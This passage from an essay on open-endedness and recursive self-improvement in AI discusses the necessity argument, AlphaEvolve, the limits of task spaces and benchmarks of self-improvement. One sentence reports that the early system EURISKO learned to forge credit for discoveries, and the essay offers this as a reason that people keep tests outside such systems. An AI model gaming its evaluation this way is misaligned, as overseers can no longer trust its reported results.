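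|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another maze | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| A puzzle with random rules | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Booking a trip on an unfamiliar website | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

A search that scores only learning potential picks the maze, one that also scores novelty picks the random puzzle, and only one that uses the full score picks the booking. But if b is large, the last term would make the search reject stepping stones that look nothing like the examples, such as the crescent that led to the skull on Picbreeder. Jiang and colleagues leave open how strong the term should be.

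### Must a superhuman intelligence be open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues make the strongest claim. Their argument has five steps:

1. A superhuman intelligence, by definition, does a wide range of tasks better than any human.
2. People build up knowledge and technology through open-ended invention.
3. A superhuman intelligence must therefore be capable of open-ended invention too.
4. A model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended.
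5. The fastest path to superhuman intelligence therefore combines such models with open-ended algorithms that gather new data.

Step 3 follows from the first two if the "wide range of tasks" includes making discoveries, but it describes what the finished system can do, not how developers must train it.

A system whose discoveries no person could follow would fail the learnability condition in the formal definition of open-endedness for human observers, but it could still be superhuman. So the definitions do not show that a superhuman intelligence must be open-ended for humans, the observers Hughes and colleagues consider most important.

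For step 4, Hughes and colleagues reason that if a model can learn the patterns in a dataset, an observer can learn them too and will then find nothing new in the model's output. But no person could absorb a dataset the size of the internet, and they agree that a model may look open-ended to someone with limited memory. They also point out that a model's output depends on its prompt as well as its training. Given an outside test of which answers are right, even a model whose weights never change could in principle keep combining ideas in new ways.

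Step 5 is an unproven empirical claim. Hughes and colleagues concede that a sufficient dataset must be possible, since any superhuman system will have been trained on some total amount of data. They claim only that nobody could collect it efficiently in advance, because people rarely keep full records of how ideas and inventions develop. That is plausible, but only experiments can show which way of collecting data is more efficient.

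### How the 2024 forecast turned out

In 2024 Hughes and colleagues predicted that improvement from scaling up models on passive data alone would soon plateau and not be enough for superhuman intelligence. By passive data they mean data collected without the model's involvement, such as web pages. They gave no date and no measure of a plateau, so we can check the prediction only roughly.

OpenAI presented GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as a step forward in scaling up this kind of training. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7 per cent and the earlier GPT-4o 9.3 per cent. But o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, scored 87.3 per cent. On a test made of paid freelance programming jobs, GPT-4.5 did better, scoring 32.6 per cent to o3-mini's 10.8 per cent. Scaling still helped,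 but reinforcement learning helped much more on problems with checkable answers.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a cleaner test in January 2025. It applied reinforcement learning to a model trained on passive data, with a simple reward for correct, properly formatted answers. The model's score on the same competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

The prediction has held up so far in that leading developers no longer rely on passive data alone. Its claim that scaling alone would stall remains unproven, because developers now add reinforcement learning to nearly all their leading models.

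This change in method supports open-endedness less than it seems to. DeepSeek's model practised on a fixed collection of problems. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry worth about $10 billion that sells training environments to AI laboratories by the thousand. An expert in company buyouts, for example, designs the simulated office, the task and the marking scheme. According to the post, AI agents are beginning to speed up this work, but people still decide which jobs are worth simulating.

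Absolute Zero is closer to open-ended learning, because it improved by solving problems it had written itself. But those problems are all short Python programs. Developers also rarely publish how much of a leading model's improvement comes from machine-generated tasks.

### AlphaEvolve and new discoveries

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better programs with the help of language models:

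1. A person provides a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate.
2. The system picks earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. The database keeps programs that score well or differ usefully from the rest, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, from a method Volker Strassen published in 1969, needed 49. DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75 per cent and improved on it in about 20 per cent. It also sped up one part of the training of Gemini, the model behind AlphaEvolve, by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent.

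AlphaEvolve's search resembles open-ended methods in its archive, its mutations and its preference for variety, but each run optimizes one score that a person chose. When that score is the number of multiplications, there is nothing left to improve once the system reaches the minimum. Hughes and colleagues described FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system of this kind, as limited to specific domains, and called scaling code evolution to a general setting an open problem. AlphaEvolve works in many more domains, but a person still has to choose each problem and write an evaluator for it.

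General-purpose models that prove new theorems need even less preparation, since they can start from a question in ordinary language. But a person usually asks the question, and the model stops when it has an answer. A single proof isn't a sequence of discoveries, so it doesn't meet the definition of open-endedness. The mathematical community together with its models is a better candidate, because each theorem leads someone to ask new questions.

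These results therefore count against one version of the necessity claim, that only an open-ended system can discover anything new. Supporters can reply that the models already use a version of the scientific method, since they propose a proof, test it and try again. That is a fair description of the search, but the search would be open-ended only if the models also chose the problem.

### The edge of the task space

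The most common objection to open-endedness as a route to general intelligence is that every known system eventually runs out of new things to learn. Stanley and colleagues wrote that novelty search and quality diversity methods are "destined to stop producing anything interesting within days of launching". POET and AdA lasted longer, but the range of their environments limited them too.

Supporters reply that these are limits of particular worlds, and that a richer world would remove them. Clune wants a way of describing environments that can express any possible environment, a property he calls "Darwin Complete". Jiang and colleagues suggest using the internet, which keeps growing and already contains the tasks people care about. But a richer world also contains far more useless tasks. Clune concedes that the space of all possible environments may be too large to search, and suggests limiting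 it to worlds that obey our physics.

In practice, people narrow the search. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), an explainer on a Chinese technology site, traces attempts at self-improving AI since 1981 and finds that the goals, the tests and the authority to judge results have always come from outside the system. One reason to keep them outside is that programs cheat. EURISKO, the earliest system the explainer covers, learned to forge credit for discoveries.

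Supporters can accept this human role. Scientists also depend on other people to fund and check their work, and Jiang and colleagues see human guidance as a way to steer the search towards useful tasks. But accepting it changes the claim. If people must keep supplying the examples and tests, general intelligence would come from a collaboration between people and the open-ended system, and progress may depend on how fast people can supply them.

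### What supporters are building in 2026

The field's main advocates now have companies of their own. The founders of Recursive include Clune and Tim Rocktäschel, a co-author of both *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* and the 2024 necessity paper. On its home page, Recursive says that the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that improves itself "via open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". It had fewer than 30 employees and no product when it raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). In *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), its chief executive, Socher, describes the goal as a "Eureka machine" that would eventually make nearly all of humanity's future inventions.

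The company's first results are more modest. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports record scores on three benchmarks, two for training small language models efficiently and one for speeding up code on graphics processors. The system proposes an idea, runs an experiment to test it and uses the result to choose the next idea, but like AlphaEvolve, it works towards a target that people set.

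Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that helped create the Darwin Gödel Machine, has set up a laboratory for self-improving AI. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* argues that evolution produced human intelligence under tight resource limits, and that working with less computing power than its rivals will push the company towards more adaptable designs. Clune, by contrast, expects the AI-GA approach to win partly because it can use vast amounts of computing. Evolution can support either view, because each animal had limited resources but the total across all animals was huge.

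Both companies aim at recursive self-improvement, in which improving an AI system makes it better at making further improvements. This differs from open-endedness because a system could keep getting faster at improving one score without ever taking on a new kind of problem.

The evidence so far shows that AI systems can improve themselves, but there is little sign that each improvement helps produce the next. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing new ones, but that nobody has shown reliable acceleration. Huxiu describes one system, AIDE², that ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improved versions, which also did better on unfamiliar tasks, but nobody showed that the later versions were better at making improvements. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through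 Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Tang, 2026), a model designed teams of copies of itself, judged their work and then trained on the records. After two rounds it achieved 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per output token, but two rounds are too few to show whether the gains would continue.

Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, tested 13 leading models on 45 tasks from AI research, such as choosing training data or designing a network. Each task has a working baseline and a best possible score, and a model's result is the share of the gap between them that it closes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7 per cent of the gap on average, and no model averaged more than 6.2 per cent on tasks about pre-training, the stage that uses passive data. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also concludes that AI can't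 yet do this, based on early evidence from a different test. Low scores on both tests show that models can't yet do the research alone, but they may still speed it up.

AI models may speed up AI development considerably. In a report, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved as much in the past year as they would have in two years at the earlier pace, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before selling shares to the public and removed the most useful evidence from the published version. Even if the estimate is right, it measures progress by researchers working with AI, so it supports the idea of human-AI collaboration better than the idea of an open-ended algorithm.

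### Evidence that would separate the positions

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible route | A system that writes its own tasks and checks keeps gaining on tasks outside its original domain, with no additions from people | Such systems keep levelling off even when their networks and task spaces grow |
| Fastest route | From the same starting model and with the same total cost, training on tasks the system invents beats training on tasks that experts write | Expert-written tasks do as well or better on tests that neither side has seen |
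| Necessary property | Models trained on fixed data keep failing at discovery, however large they become | A model trained once on fixed data makes discoveries across many fields |
| Recursive gains | An improved system beats its ancestor at improving the same third system, given equal resources | The improved system does better on tasks but no better at making improvements |

Comparing invented tasks with expert-written ones is the most practical of these tests, because laboratories already use both kinds. The comparison would have to count the resources used to write, check and discard tasks, which are large for generated environments. The test of the necessity claim applies only to the claim that open-ended training is necessary. If the definition of superhuman intelligence includes endless discovery, no experiment could find a superhuman system that lacks it.
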